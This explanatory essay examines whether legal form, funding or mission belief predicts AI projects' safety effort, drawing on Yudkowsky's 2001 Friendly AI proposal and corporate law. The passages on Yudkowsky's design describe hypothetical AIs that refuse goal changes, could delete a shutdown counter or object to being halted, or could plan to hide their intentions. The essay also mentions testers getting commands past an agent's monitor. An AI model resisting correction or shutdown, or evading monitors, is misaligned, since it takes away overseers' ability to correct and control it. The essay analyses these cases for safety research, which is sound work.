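# Do legal form, funding or belief in the mission explain how much effort AI projects put into safety?

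## What counts as safety effort, and what might predict it

AI safety is the work of making artificial intelligence systems behave as their developers and users intend, and of limiting the damage when they do not. The organisations that build AI do much of this work themselves. They test models for dangerous abilities, train them to refuse harmful requests, monitor them in use and study how they work inside. Some laws now require part of this work, but projects choose how much more to do, and their choices vary widely.

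A project's safety effort might depend on its legal form (the kind of legal entity it is), its funding, or what its leaders believe about AI and their own chances of making it safe. Another possible explanation is that competitors and regulators shape every project's conduct, whatever its legal form, funding or beliefs. The question dates back to at least 2001, when a proposal recommended thorough safety design for nonprofits and lighter precautions for companies.

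A project's statements about danger are not enough to show how much effort it puts into safety. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, compared nine AI companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). It found that five had published safety frameworks, documents that describe severe dangers their models might pose and what the companies would do about them. The five include Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and xAI, which makes Grok. Anthropic listed separate teams for alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), attack testing and safeguards. The institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and no procedure linking a crossed danger threshold to a decision about release.

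Two invented projects, Alder and Birch, show the contrast more cleanly. Each employs forty engineers and is building an agent, an AI system that carries out long tasks by itself, to maintain its clients' server software. Both warn on their websites that a capable agent might one day resist correction. Alder's engineers design for that possibility from the start. Every command from the agent passes through a separate monitoring program, and the off switch sits on hardware that the agent cannot reach. Before training anything, Alder reserves a tenth of its computing power for safety tests. When outside testers get commands past the monitor, Alder delays its launch by two months to rebuild the monitor. Birch's engineers build the fastest agent they can. In the two weeks before launch, two of them add a filter that blocks a list of destructive commands.

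Alder practises thorough design. Its engineers build safety features into the system before anyone strictly needs them, and they keep resources in reserve. Birch takes minimal precautions, adding a few cheap safeguards to a system designed for other ends. These may well be enough for its present product, since an agent that only restarts crashed programs might need nothing more than a filter. But if the model were much stronger, Birch would have to redesign a product that its customers were already using, while Alder would already have the monitor, the switch and the staff.

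### Amounts and shares

Safety effort means the work, money, computing power and delay that a project spends on making its AI safe. Delay is the easiest to overlook because it does not appear in a budget. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites an example from the registration statement that Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, in which the company says it has held back releases, and limited early access to some models, so that safety measures could keep pace.

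One can measure safety effort as an amount (the safety level) or as a fraction of the project's whole budget (the safety share), and the two measures can rank projects in opposite orders. The research group Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's expenses at $9.7 billion and those of the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai at roughly $0.3 billion each. If Anthropic spent 4 percent of its budget on safety, that would be $388 million, more than either Chinese company's total expenses. If Z.ai spent 20 percent, its safety share would be five times Anthropic's, but its safety level would be about a sixth of Anthropic's. These percentages are hypothetical because Epoch AI's breakdown lists research computing, computing that serves customers, staff and other costs, but not safety.

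The share and the total amount of safety effort also diverge when a company grows. In Gan's model of a frontier company, one that trains models at or near the highest current level of capability, computing power doubles every six months. A company that kept 5 percent of its computing for safety would double its safety computing in six months without changing its priorities.

### Inputs, outputs and practices

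The most direct way to measure safety effort is to count the staff, money and computing power devoted to it. Anthropic has called computing power "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (reported in Wheatley 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that outside researchers could start by using public sources to estimate how companies divide their computing power and how many researchers they employ.

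Few figures are available on safety staffing in particular. In a survey, the Future of Life Institute asked its nine companies how many full-time technical staff worked on safety research. Five responded to the survey, but only Z.ai gave a figure, "10+", for a team that works on immediate product safety, such as stopping users from tricking a model past its rules. The columnist Parmy Olson tried a rough count from outside the companies and concluded in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026) that the people working to make AI safe "might fit on a single transatlantic flight".

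The best-documented figure for safety inputs covers one company for one week. In September 2026 Anthropic proposed, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, that companies report how they allocate computing power, and it gave its own figures as a first example. Safety work took about 6 percent of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development between July 13 and July 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Anthropic also uses computing power to serve customers, so safety work would be a smaller share of the company's total. Gan adds that the estimate relies on best-effort labels, and that Anthropic manages its computing power as a single pool without planning it by individual workload. Anthropic also cautioned that the percentage cannot represent its whole safety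 effort, because safety research usually needs far less computing power than training a frontier model, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report.

Input measures mislead mainly because it is unclear what counts as "safety". A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose regular public reports on computing power that would count any work that strengthens models at all as capability research, even if it also helps safety. A company that labels its own projects could count the same work as safety. Their sample report, with illustrative numbers, gives 4 percent of computing power to research that barely strengthens the models and another 4 percent to monitoring for misuse by customers, so counting the monitoring as safety effort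 raises the total from 4 to 8 percent. Companies also have a reason to relabel work once a rule or their reputation depends on the figure. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) look for a definition that would survive such relabelling, but accept that the boundary is too fuzzy for a perfect one.

Percentages can also have different bases, as in two benchmarks that Gan cites. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to the alignment of superintelligent AI. As the company bought more chips, that fixed amount became a smaller share of its total. In 2024, a group of researchers led by Yoshua Bengio called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use, an amount that would grow with the budgets.

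Outputs, such as published research, are far easier to collect than inputs, but a count of papers treats them all as equal and gives little information about which dangers they address. *Whose Safety?* (2026) examined 2,182 safety papers published between 2020 and 2025 and found that 72 percent were on interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or alignment training. The catastrophic risks that dominate the public case for AI safety were almost absent. A company could therefore publish heavily on safety and still do little about the dangers its executives describe in interviews. Counting papers can also understate a project's effort, since it would miss Alder's monitor and off switch.

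Practices are what a project does or commits to doing, such as testing a model before release, letting outsiders test it, protecting employees who report problems, and holding a model back if it crosses a danger threshold. They come closest to capturing the difference between Alder and Birch. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored companies' public conduct against promises they had made to the US government. The Future of Life Institute's comparison is broader; seven outside experts graded companies using 37 indicators in six areas.

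Measures of practice depend on disclosure. The White House study found no evidence that Stability AI, an image-generation company, protected the files that make up its trained models, so it gave no point. Stability may have had no such protection, or it may have kept its protections private, as security teams often do. The institute admits that its own index has the same weakness, because companies control what they disclose and it cannot verify their claims independently. Recording only whether a practice exists can also make a company look more careful than it is. OpenAI told the institute that outside experts had tested its latest flagship model, but they finished only after the company's own staff were already using it widely, which is late for catching a danger that begins inside the company.

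Some legal forms may encourage disclosure, so organisations with those forms would do well on such scores partly because outsiders can see more of what they do. Legal form also enters the scores directly. One of the institute's 37 indicators is company structure, meaning whether a company's legal set-up includes enforceable commitments that put safety ahead of profit, so a company with an unusual structure earns some credit for the structure. With equal weights, the indicator would make up about 4 percent of the overall score (one of four indicators in one of six areas), though the experts were free to weigh it as they liked. A fair test of legal form should leave it out, even though that share is small.

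### The main legal forms

A nonprofit has no owners. It may charge for its services and pay competitive salaries, but it must put any surplus back into its stated purpose, and its board is responsible for seeing that it does. An ordinary company belongs to its shareholders, who elect the directors and have a claim on the profits. Its directors can still spend heavily on safety if they judge that this serves the business.

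A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Anthropic is one, and its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) states that its purpose is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of ...". How heavily the directors weigh that purpose is mostly up to them and whoever appoints them.

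A university group is usually part of a larger institution, which employs its staff and administers its grants. A government body is created by a law or an executive decision, funded mainly with public money, and accountable to ministers or a legislature.

Real projects mix these forms. At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation controls a public benefit corporation, and Google DeepMind is a unit of a large listed company. For such projects, knowing who appoints the directors and who can overrule them can be more informative than a single label.

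### Funding and mission belief

Funding covers how much money a project has, who provides it, and on what terms. A donor may pay for safety research and expect nothing back, whereas an investor expects a return and a customer expects a working product by a certain date. The amount of money limits how much safety work a project can do, but the terms may have more influence on the share of its effort that goes to safety. Funding also overlaps with legal form, because a nonprofit cannot sell equity and so has no direct access to the largest source of private capital.

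Mission belief is the belief that powerful AI is coming, that the project's own work may produce it, and that a good outcome can be achieved by design. The third part, tractability belief, deserves separate attention because a team convinced that AI is dangerous but that nothing it does will change the outcome has little reason to build Alder's monitor. A team that expects someone else to produce powerful AI also has little reason to build the monitor.

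Belief is the hardest of the possible predictors to observe. Outsiders know it mostly from what leaders say, and the Future of Life Institute, looking at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, judged stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". Inferring belief from safety spending would make belief explain that spending by definition, so no evidence could count against the explanation.

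### Predictors, causes and confounders

A predictor is a feature that lets one guess a project's safety effort better than chance. A cause is a feature that would change the effort if it alone were changed. Many predictors are not causes, often because of a confounder, a third factor that influences both the predictor and the effort and so makes them look linked.

Founders' fear of AI is the most obvious confounder, because it may lead them both to choose an unusual legal form and to spend more on safety. The following example divides twenty hypothetical projects.

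| Founders | Legal form | Projects | Safety share of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear AI | Public benefit corporation | 8 | 10% |
| Fear AI | Ordinary company | 2 | 10% |
| Do not fear AI | Public benefit corporation | 2 | 2% |
| Do not fear AI | Ordinary company | 8 | 2% |

The ten public benefit corporations spend an average of 8.4 percent of their budgets on safety and the ten ordinary companies 3.6 percent, so legal form is a good predictor of safety spending. But under either form, companies whose founders fear AI spend 10 percent and the rest spend 2 percent. A law that turned every ordinary company into a public benefit corporation would therefore not increase safety spending.

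A donor or job-seeker looking for careful projects can use a trait that predicts safety effort without knowing why it does, but a legislator who wants to make projects more careful by changing their legal form needs to know whether legal form affects safety effort.

The remedy in the table is to compare projects whose founders hold the same beliefs. That is easy with twenty imaginary projects, but the institute's index covers only nine real ones, and sorting them by belief, legal form and funding leaves most groups with one member or none. Finding a confounder also doesn't prove that legal form has no effect. Frightened founders may choose an unusual form because they expect to lose control and want the safety budget to outlast them. While they remain in charge, their company would look like an ordinary one run by people who share their fears. Any effect of the form would appear only after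 the founders had left or investors had begun to press for cuts.

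## The 2001 proposal: thorough design for nonprofits, lighter precautions for companies

In June 2001 the Singularity Institute, a small charity that hoped to build an AI more intelligent than any human, published *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a nearly book-length design document by one of its researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky. Most of it concerns how to give a machine goals that stay benevolent as the machine becomes more capable. A few pages discuss the projects that would build AI, and set a stricter standard for nonprofits than for companies (Yudkowsky 2001). Yudkowsky's reasons involve legal form, money and belief, and he does not always distinguish between them.

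"Friendly AI" is his name for AI systems that help people and do not harm them. He applies it to any system advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals, with no upper limit on intelligence. An AI that could rewrite its own code might become more intelligent, use the extra intelligence to rewrite the code better, and soon pass human ability. This possibility is called a hard takeoff. He therefore rules out any safeguard that works only while the machine is not very clever, or only while it believes something false, because such a safeguard could work well at first and fail completely later.

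### Two standards

Yudkowsky divides safety work into structure and content. Structure is the set of mechanisms an AI uses to hold, question and revise its goals. Content is what the programmers teach it about which actions help or harm people.

For a nonprofit, the standard is "supersaturated Friendliness", meaning as much structure and content as the AI could usefully hold at its level of intelligence. The builders would add safeguards two or more stages of development before the AI needed them and let it avoid anything that looked even slightly harmful. They would also try to complete the last 10 percent of the function, which takes 90 percent of the effort.

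A company would build each structural feature one stage before it became necessary. For content, it would follow a "90/10" policy and implement only the 10 percent that gives 90 percent of the function. If complete content took 1,000 hours of work, the company would stop after about 100, while the nonprofit would spend another 900 on the last tenth of the function. Those extra hours make little commercial sense and are justified only if the remaining failures could be catastrophic. The company standard is still strict enough that Birch, with its last-minute filter, would fail it.

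He asked less of companies for several reasons. Commercial researchers may have little say over how much time and money goes to safety. Customers may not want a very cautious product, and he imagined a data-mining program that argues with the chief executive against layoffs because they might be harmful. He also thought that the commercial systems of April 2001 were unlikely to threaten humanity. He mainly wanted companies to aim for "forwards compatibility", a design to which engineers could later add stronger safeguards without starting again. For example, he advised them to keep all of an AI's goals in one explicit system. Engineers can split one system into independent drives much more easily than they can merge scattered drives into one.

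The two standards also differ in the aims of the projects they cover. Yudkowsky's company standard is for firms that sell products and seriously believe their project may eventually surpass human intelligence. He justifies the nonprofit standard partly by his institute's stated goal of deliberately building superhuman AI. He sets no standard for a nonprofit with modest aims or for a company that sets out to build superhuman AI, and we would need both to separate the effect of legal form from the effect of aims.

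### Three structural features

The structure has three features, which Yudkowsky illustrates with invented conversations. In one, a programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and the AI decides to turn the universe into copies of the programmer. When the programmer objects and asks it to revise its goals, the AI refuses because revised goals would lead to fewer copies.

An AI need not be malicious to refuse a change to its goals. Suppose it has three goals and a programmer wants to delete one. If the AI allows the change, its future self will pursue only two of its present goals instead of all three, so preventing the change is better by the goals it has now.

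"External reference semantics" removes that motive. The AI treats its goals as hypotheses about what friendly behaviour is and the programmers' statements as evidence, so a correction gives it useful information. An AI needs this feature once it can resist changes to its goals, or can work out that protecting them would help to fulfil them. Yudkowsky thought the feature was simple enough to add to any existing system that stored its goals explicitly.

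A cruder fix would be to tell the AI to keep the programmer satisfied with its goals. In the second conversation, an AI with that instruction offers to rewire the programmer's brain for maximum satisfaction, because it doesn't understand why the programmer's approval mattered. "Shaper/anchor semantics" addresses this by giving the AI a model of where moral judgements come from, including the influences ("shapers") that lead people to them, such as a sense of fairness or a belief about the facts. The training could begin with typing errors. When a programmer types "Fierndly" and corrects it to "Friendly", the AI learns to distinguish what she meant from what she typed. Later it learns to recognise an instruction that rests on a factual mistake. An AI needs at least a basic version of shaper/anchor semantics once its decisions depend on where its idea of friendliness came from, and a full version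 before it makes moral decisions of its own.

"Causal validity semantics" extends the same attitude to the AI's whole design. The AI regards its own code, including the code that handles its goals, as the result of human intentions that may have been carried out wrongly. If the programmers decided their entire approach was mistaken, the AI could agree and rewrite itself. An AI needs this feature once it can understand its own architecture, or could suspect that its makers were wrong about nearly everything.

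Structure alone is not enough. In the third conversation the AI has this last feature and readily agrees to change its goals, but it has already transformed the American Midwest while the two were talking. It does not stop to check before acting until the fourth, after the programmers have added ethical rules and repeatedly tested its judgement.

Under the timetable, a company stays "one stage ahead" by preparing for the next version of its program. If the program stores its goals explicitly but cannot yet resist changes to them, and the company expects the next version to be able to, it would add external reference semantics now. A nonprofit would have added it earlier and would already be preparing the model of human moral judgement. Even a nonprofit could not do everything in advance, because causal validity semantics requires an AI that knows it has source code. This is presumably why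 the nonprofit standard refers to what a mind of the AI's present intelligence can hold.

### Eurisko and the improvements counter

Yudkowsky wanted one precaution in every system that improves itself, whoever built it and for whatever purpose. His example of a project without it is Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that created and refined its own heuristics, or rules of thumb. Nothing like it had existed before, and Yudkowsky argues that Lenat took a tiny but real risk of a hard takeoff when he first switched it on. Eurisko had no safeguard against a hard takeoff, but such a program turned out to be incapable of one. As far as Yudkowsky knew, nobody had thought of Eurisko as a risk. He contrasts this with the Manhattan Project, where physicists took seriously an allegedly three-in-a-million chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and eventually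 wrote a paper showing that it could not.

Eurisko is a single case, and he says it lacked the safeguard because it did not occur to anyone that the program might need one. That explanation has nothing to do with ownership or money.

The precaution he proposes is an "improvements counter", which works as follows for a program of Eurisko's type:

1. The program adds one to a running total whenever it creates or refines a heuristic, successfully adjusts a setting or makes a discovery. On a normal day it makes about 1,000 such improvements.
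2. After each one, a separate module checks how many have occurred in the past 24 hours.
3. If the number reaches 50,000, the module pages the programmers, saves the program's state and shuts it down.

The threshold is fifty normal days of progress in one day, so ordinary variation should never trigger it. Checking after every improvement takes almost no computing power. An hourly check could come too late, because a fast machine might change a great deal in an hour.

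A more flexible version counts improvements since a programmer last approved the program's progress. At the normal rate, the program would make only 14,000 improvements during a two-week holiday, so the staff could leave it running. If it began making 10,000 an hour, it would reach the limit in five hours unless someone kept approving the changes. Yudkowsky also suggests a warning at 10,000 improvements and a halt to self-improvement at 50,000, with a shutdown only if the total still climbs to 51,000.

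The counter appeals to companies because it is useful even if no takeoff ever comes. Engineers do not want their program to change beyond recognition overnight, and they sometimes need it to stay fixed while they make a set of coordinated changes. The counter is therefore hard to classify as safety effort, since a company might install it without considering superhuman AI.

The counter could miss a program that made a few improvements of very high quality, or one that reached general intelligence within its first 50,000 improvements. A program able to edit its own code might delete the counter, perhaps taking it for a bug, and a still more capable one might notice that it had been switched off for eight hours and object. The counter also does nothing to make the AI's goals better. It gives the programmers time, but Yudkowsky estimates that even combined with a friendly top-level goal and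 external reference semantics, it provides only about a quarter of what they would need to manage the AI's growth safely. He concedes that a company following his lighter standard would have "a lot of work to do" if it suddenly faced a hard takeoff, and might not have time to do it.

Yudkowsky also describes an expensive precaution, a "flight recorder". A project would run its AI on fully predictable hardware and record every input with exact timing, so that it could reconstruct the AI's state at any past moment. Investigators could then search for the moment when the AI first formed a plan to hide its intentions, using tools developed since then. Rerunning the whole history would take as much computing power as the AI had used since its creation. Yudkowsky expected only very large and well-funded projects to be able to afford this. He doubted that his own nonprofit institute could do so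 at the start, though it would have been free to build a flight recorder if it had the money. A rich company might have had the money but not wanted to spend it that way.

### Legal form, cost and belief

Yudkowsky argues that nonprofits have "greater freedom of action" to add safeguards early, but he leaves open whether they will. Elsewhere he suggests that if the public came to approve of AI, nonprofits might catch up with companies, because donations depend more on public approval than commercial funding does. He counts this as an advantage only to the degree that nonprofits are more aware of safety or spend more effort on it. A nonprofit could instead use its freedom to pursue faster results. Yudkowsky had no data on whether nonprofits take more care over safety, but later surveys of AI projects provide some.

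His argument about money begins with a prediction that even a project racing towards superhuman AI would spend at most a tenth as many programmer-hours on safety as on everything else. If the rest of the AI took 100,000 hours, safety would take at most 10,000, and skipping it would save at most about 9 percent of the total work. Having twice as many equally good programmers would speed a project up far more. He concludes that differences in funding and in the researchers' ability would affect a project's speed much more than safety work would. If he is right, even a poorly funded project can do the essential safety work, and a rich one has little to gain by skipping it.

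He made an exception for projects with enough computing power to produce an AI by directed evolution, generating many variants and keeping the best without understanding how the result works. Safety would then be harder to achieve and might take most of the programmers' effort, so a project that "cheated" by skipping that work would finish first. He thought humanity might survive if ten leading projects were competing under those conditions, but not if there were a hundred. Today's developers don't use directed evolution, but they train models with vast amounts of computing power and only partly understand the results. Their method is closer to his exception than to the hand-built design for which he made the prediction.

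Current figures are not enough to determine whether safety takes as little effort as Yudkowsky expected. Anthropic's figure of about 6 percent for one week looks consistent with a ratio of more than ten to one, but it measures computing power rather than programmer-hours. It also reflects how much the company used, whereas Yudkowsky was predicting how much would be needed.

Yudkowsky expects, "and hopes", that the projects closest to a hard takeoff will be those trying to cause one, and that they will be more aware of safety than others. This is plausible, because people who set out to build a superhuman mind have at least considered that it might be dangerous. But someone could also pursue a takeoff because he assumes that a more intelligent machine will naturally be kind. Yudkowsky's expectation therefore depends on whether these projects believe that safety is a tractable problem.

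These are all expectations, and he does not compare real projects. Eurisko is his main example of another project, and his own institute had not yet begun to write its AI. He also had an interest in the answer because he worked for a charity that was asking for donations. However, he assigned his charity the more demanding standard.

### Early replies

One of the first responses came from Ben Goertzel, who was also trying to build general AI, with a system called Novamente. *Novamente goal system* (Goertzel, 2002) explained how he might give it a Friendliness goal. His team could constantly strengthen that goal and encourage the system to treat its other goals as means to it. He doubted that this would last, because an AI that modified itself would sooner or later make a small error that left it slightly worse at judging what was friendly. It would then use that poorer judgement to guide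 its next modification, and the errors could build up. He thought regular contact with friendly humans might be the only way to keep its idea of friendliness close to theirs, but he did not claim it would work.

Two months later, in a longer essay on AI morality, Goertzel (2002) wrote that he thought a well-designed AI was extremely likely to lose its friendly goals through self-modification, while Yudkowsky apparently thought this fairly unlikely. Goertzel admitted that no one had the mathematics to decide between them. Both men took the danger seriously, so they would have given similar answers to a survey about belief in the mission. But they disagreed about which design would help, so two projects with equal concern and equal budgets could have built quite different safeguards.

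The most direct challenge to the 2001 proposal concerned politics. Yudkowsky had argued against regulation because he thought legislators would choose rules that sounded safe, such as unbreakable commands like those in Isaac Asimov's fiction, over rules that worked. He compared a safety law to one requiring programmers to write modular code, in which each part does a separate job. Programmers who did not understand the idea would write code that only looked modular. He preferred to rely on the most advanced projects having the brightest researchers, who would be most likely to solve the problem. His institute has since moved far from that position. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a proposal from its governance team by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, calls for a halt to dangerous AI development.

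In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard called the neglect of politics a fundamental error. He argued that researchers' intentions would hardly matter, because the most powerful AIs would run on "$5,000,000,000 computers owned by wealthy organizations" rather than on researchers' desktops. The owners would decide what the machines valued. Companies would choose profit, and governments would choose political and military power. Researchers might want to serve everyone, but they would work for these organisations, sell them their ideas or see governments seize their work. He thought only a strong public movement that pushed governments to regulate could protect the general interest, as such movements had with dangerous cars and pollution.

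Yudkowsky (2003) replied the next day, in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, that few people want to destroy the world and the real danger is that someone will do it by accident. He argued that people who fight over whose orders an AI should follow assume it will follow orders, which is the unsolved problem. In his view, a company that tried to build a superhuman AI devoted to profit would get one that pursued something nobody had intended. He knew of no guidelines that could make a project safe unless its researchers understood the problem well enough to have written the guidelines themselves.

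Yudkowsky mentions legal form only once in his reply, when answering the warning that wealthy organisations would buy the important discoveries: "SIAI is a nonprofit, and I am not for sale at any price." This combines two protections, nonprofit status and a personal refusal to sell, and a project can have one without the other. A nonprofit cannot sell its shares, but its researchers can leave for a company, and the founder of an ordinary company can refuse to sell it. Yudkowsky added that he controlled only his own choices.

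Hibbard and Yudkowsky had different kinds of AI in mind. Hibbard imagined powerful systems that would become part of society, form close relationships with huge numbers of people and serve whoever owned them. Yudkowsky was concerned with a single AI that improved itself so quickly that nobody could correct it. He conceded that he might treat the issue as ordinary politics if officials could understand and measure the choices that mattered. Ownership and regulation therefore matter more when AI develops more gradually, because owners and officials have more time to see what a system does and change it.

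Hibbard's forecast about who would own the largest systems has held up well, as the size of Anthropic's budget suggests. He had weaker evidence for his claim that owners would override what researchers wanted. *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (Hibbard, 2005), written after Yudkowsky had revised his definition of Friendliness, cites George Davida, a professor who applied for a patent on an encryption device in 1977. According to Hibbard, the US government took over the work and threatened Davida with prison if he continued or publicised it. The case shows that a government can silence a researcher, but it is weak evidence that companies would do the same for profit. Hibbard also doubted that a small nonprofit could build advanced AI before Google, IBM, Microsoft or the US Department of Defense. If one of them built it first, the nonprofit's higher standard would protect people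 only if the winner adopted it too.

The economist Robin Hanson doubted for a different reason that a project's ownership was the main problem. He separated the worry that the winners of any race to build new kinds of minds will treat the losers badly from the worry that the machines will turn against their makers. He thought that anyone who runs a project, whether a company or a charity, already has strong reasons to prevent a rebellion, because a machine that rebels is of no use to its builder.

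Hanson pointed out a gap in his own argument. A project may enjoy most of the gains from a cooperative machine but bear only a small part of the losses from a very destructive one. If Birch is worth $50 million and its agent does $5 billion of damage to other people's servers, Birch goes bankrupt, but its owners lose at most $50 million, or 1 percent of the harm. Hanson accepted that this might justify some wider regulation.

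Hanson nevertheless expected most failures to come from poor judgement, when leaders think they have their machines under better control than they do. The worst leader's judgement matters more here than the average leader's, because even if nineteen projects out of twenty are careful, the twentieth may cause the disaster if its leader is unusually confident. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky expected an unfriendly AI by default, built by researchers "with shallow insights". He stressed a lack of understanding rather than overconfidence, but neither explanation depends on a project's legal form.

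In an October 2013 conversation, twelve years after his proposal, Yudkowsky said that a reasonable level of concern was "way, way beyond the level of concern we currently observe in AI projects". The transcript appears in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014). He did not exempt nonprofits or say that companies were worse. His remark is one observer's impression, without a count of projects, but it suggests that the pattern he had hoped for in 2001 had not appeared. He also held that a safe project would need that level of concern from the start, because he saw no way to make a powerful AI friendly after it had been built for other purposes.

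Two of the others present disputed this. Jacob Steinhardt said that the later a project adds safety, the more technical work researchers must first have done on how to add it. Building safety in from the start needs the least technical work, he said, but someone has to persuade the builders to do it. Dario Amodei, who later became chief executive of Anthropic, doubted that an AI would necessarily be dangerous just because nobody understood the inner workings of some of its parts, such as a vision system. Yudkowsky accepted many such parts, provided that they did not control how the AI changed itself. If Steinhardt was right, a project that starts with minimal precautions can still become safe, as long as someone has developed the methods and the project is willing to do the work of adding them.

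## The view that legal form decides

Yudkowsky thought nonprofits would be freer than companies to add safeguards early. The strongest argument that legal form decides safety effort is that it can preserve this freedom after the people who first wanted it have left. The safety budget then depends on who would gain from cutting it and who could stop them, and legal form largely determines both.

### From profits to lawsuits

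Suppose Alder, the careful project in the earlier example, grows until its safety work costs $10 million a year. Its managers then find they could halve the bill without any customer noticing. Whether they make the cut depends partly on who may receive the $5 million. If Alder is an ordinary company, its shareholders would benefit, so they have a reason to press for the cut. If it is a nonprofit, it must keep its surplus, so managers on fixed salaries would gain little. But they could still spend the $5 million on chips and train a stronger model sooner.

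Whether anyone can overrule a board that refuses the cut depends on who appoints its directors. Shareholders can vote out the directors of an ordinary company. A nonprofit's directors often choose their own successors, so founders can start with people who care about safety and hope they pick others like themselves. The same arrangement would also protect a board that had lost interest in safety. Companies can copy part of it, as Anthropic has with its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees choose one another and hold a special class of shares that lets them elect a majority of the company's directors.

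Directors' duties matter less than one might expect. Most lawyers think directors must aim for long-term returns to shareholders under the law of Delaware, where most large US companies incorporate. But Dammann (2024) points out in *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* that boards have wide latitude and need only declare that protecting other people serves shareholders in the long run. Alder's board could therefore keep the full $10 million even in an ordinary company. A nonprofit's directors owe their duties to its stated purpose, so its wording matters. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a Harvard Law Review chapter on OpenAI and Anthropic, quotes the purpose in OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, which is to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology that will benefit the public. A director could honestly serve that purpose by delaying a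 release or by hurrying it.

Finally, someone must be able to sue when directors neglect their duties. Shareholders can sue the directors of a company. For a nonprofit, usually only the directors themselves and the state's attorney general can sue. People who might be hurt by an unsafe system cannot enforce the directors' duties under either form, although they may be able to claim compensation after an accident.

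On this view, safety work would be best protected at a nonprofit with safety written into its purpose and a board that chooses its own members, overseen by an alert attorney general, even if its managers were not unusually virtuous. No outsider could keep the money saved by cutting safety work, no investor could replace the directors for refusing to cut it, and the attorney general could challenge them if they did.

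### Hansmann's theory of nonprofits

In 1980, the legal scholar Henry Hansmann published the leading economic theory of why nonprofits exist. He called the problem they solve "contract failure". In some trades, such as hospital care and college teaching, buyers cannot easily judge what they are getting, so a seller can promise good quality and deliver less. *Roles of Public, Private, and Nonprofit Enterprise in Human Services* explains that a ban on distributing profits gives managers less reason to do this, because it limits what they can gain.

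A client might pay $100,000 for an agent with an independent monitor, which costs $20,000 to build. The client has no way to check whether the monitor works, so an ordinary company could leave it out and pass the $20,000 to its owners. A sensible client will suspect this and may refuse to pay extra for any company's monitor, including an honest company's. A nonprofit's promise is more believable because nobody can keep the $20,000 as profit. Hansmann's theory therefore predicts that nonprofits will do well where quality matters to buyers but is hard for them to see.

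AI safety is hard to see. Even the Future of Life Institute's expert graders had to rely on what companies chose to disclose. But the theory also requires buyers to want the hidden quality. If Alder's agent wipes a client's own servers, the client suffers and would have paid to prevent it. If the agent breaks into a stranger's servers, or helps someone design a weapon, the victims may never have bought anything from Alder. A client who cares only about his own servers will not pay for protection against those harms, however much he trusts the seller. A nonprofit that provides that protection anyway has higher costs than its competitors and no extra revenue.

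The theory applies better to donors than to customers. Ellman (1982), in *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations*, argued that Hansmann should have separated the two, and that contract failure helps to explain only the nonprofits that serve donors. Someone who gives money to protect strangers from dangerous AI wants a benefit that a customer might ignore, and she cannot easily check whether the money bought it. Contract failure is therefore a better reason for a charity that studies AI risks to be a nonprofit than for a business that sells a chatbot to be one.

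*Rethinking the contract-failure theory* (2026) rejects even the claim that nonprofits are generally more trustworthy. Managers want leisure as well as income, and poor work takes less effort, so a nonprofit's managers also have a reason to cut quality. Managers of an AI project might care less about leisure than about being first to build a famous system, but the ban on distributing profits doesn't remove that motive either.

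When customers in other trades cannot judge quality, the providers are not always nonprofits. Most dental practices are for-profit, as *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) observes, even though few patients can judge a filling. Licensing and the threat of lawsuits may be enough to reassure patients. If AI developers faced similar checks, their customers would have less reason to care about legal form.

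### What Delaware requires of public benefit corporations

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* provisions require the directors of a public benefit corporation to balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. The provisions do not specify how much weight each should get. A decision about the balance satisfies the directors' duties to the company and its shareholders if it is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

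That test is easy to pass. Suppose Alder is a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is safe AI, and its board cuts safety work from 10 percent of computing power to 2 percent. The directors first read a staff report, and none has a side deal that depends on the result. A court would ask only whether any sensible person could have approved the cut, and a shortage of cash or a competitor's launch would probably be reason enough. The directors may own Alder shares that rise in value after the cut, since owning shares does not by itself create a conflict of interest. A plaintiff might do better by proving that the board never looked into the consequences. But that complaint would concern how the directors reached their decision, and they could fix the problem by reading the report and voting the same way again.

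Directors also face little personal risk. If a director with no conflict of interest fails to balance the interests, that failure does not count as disloyalty or bad faith, unless the charter provides otherwise. A company can therefore shield its directors from paying damages for such a failure.

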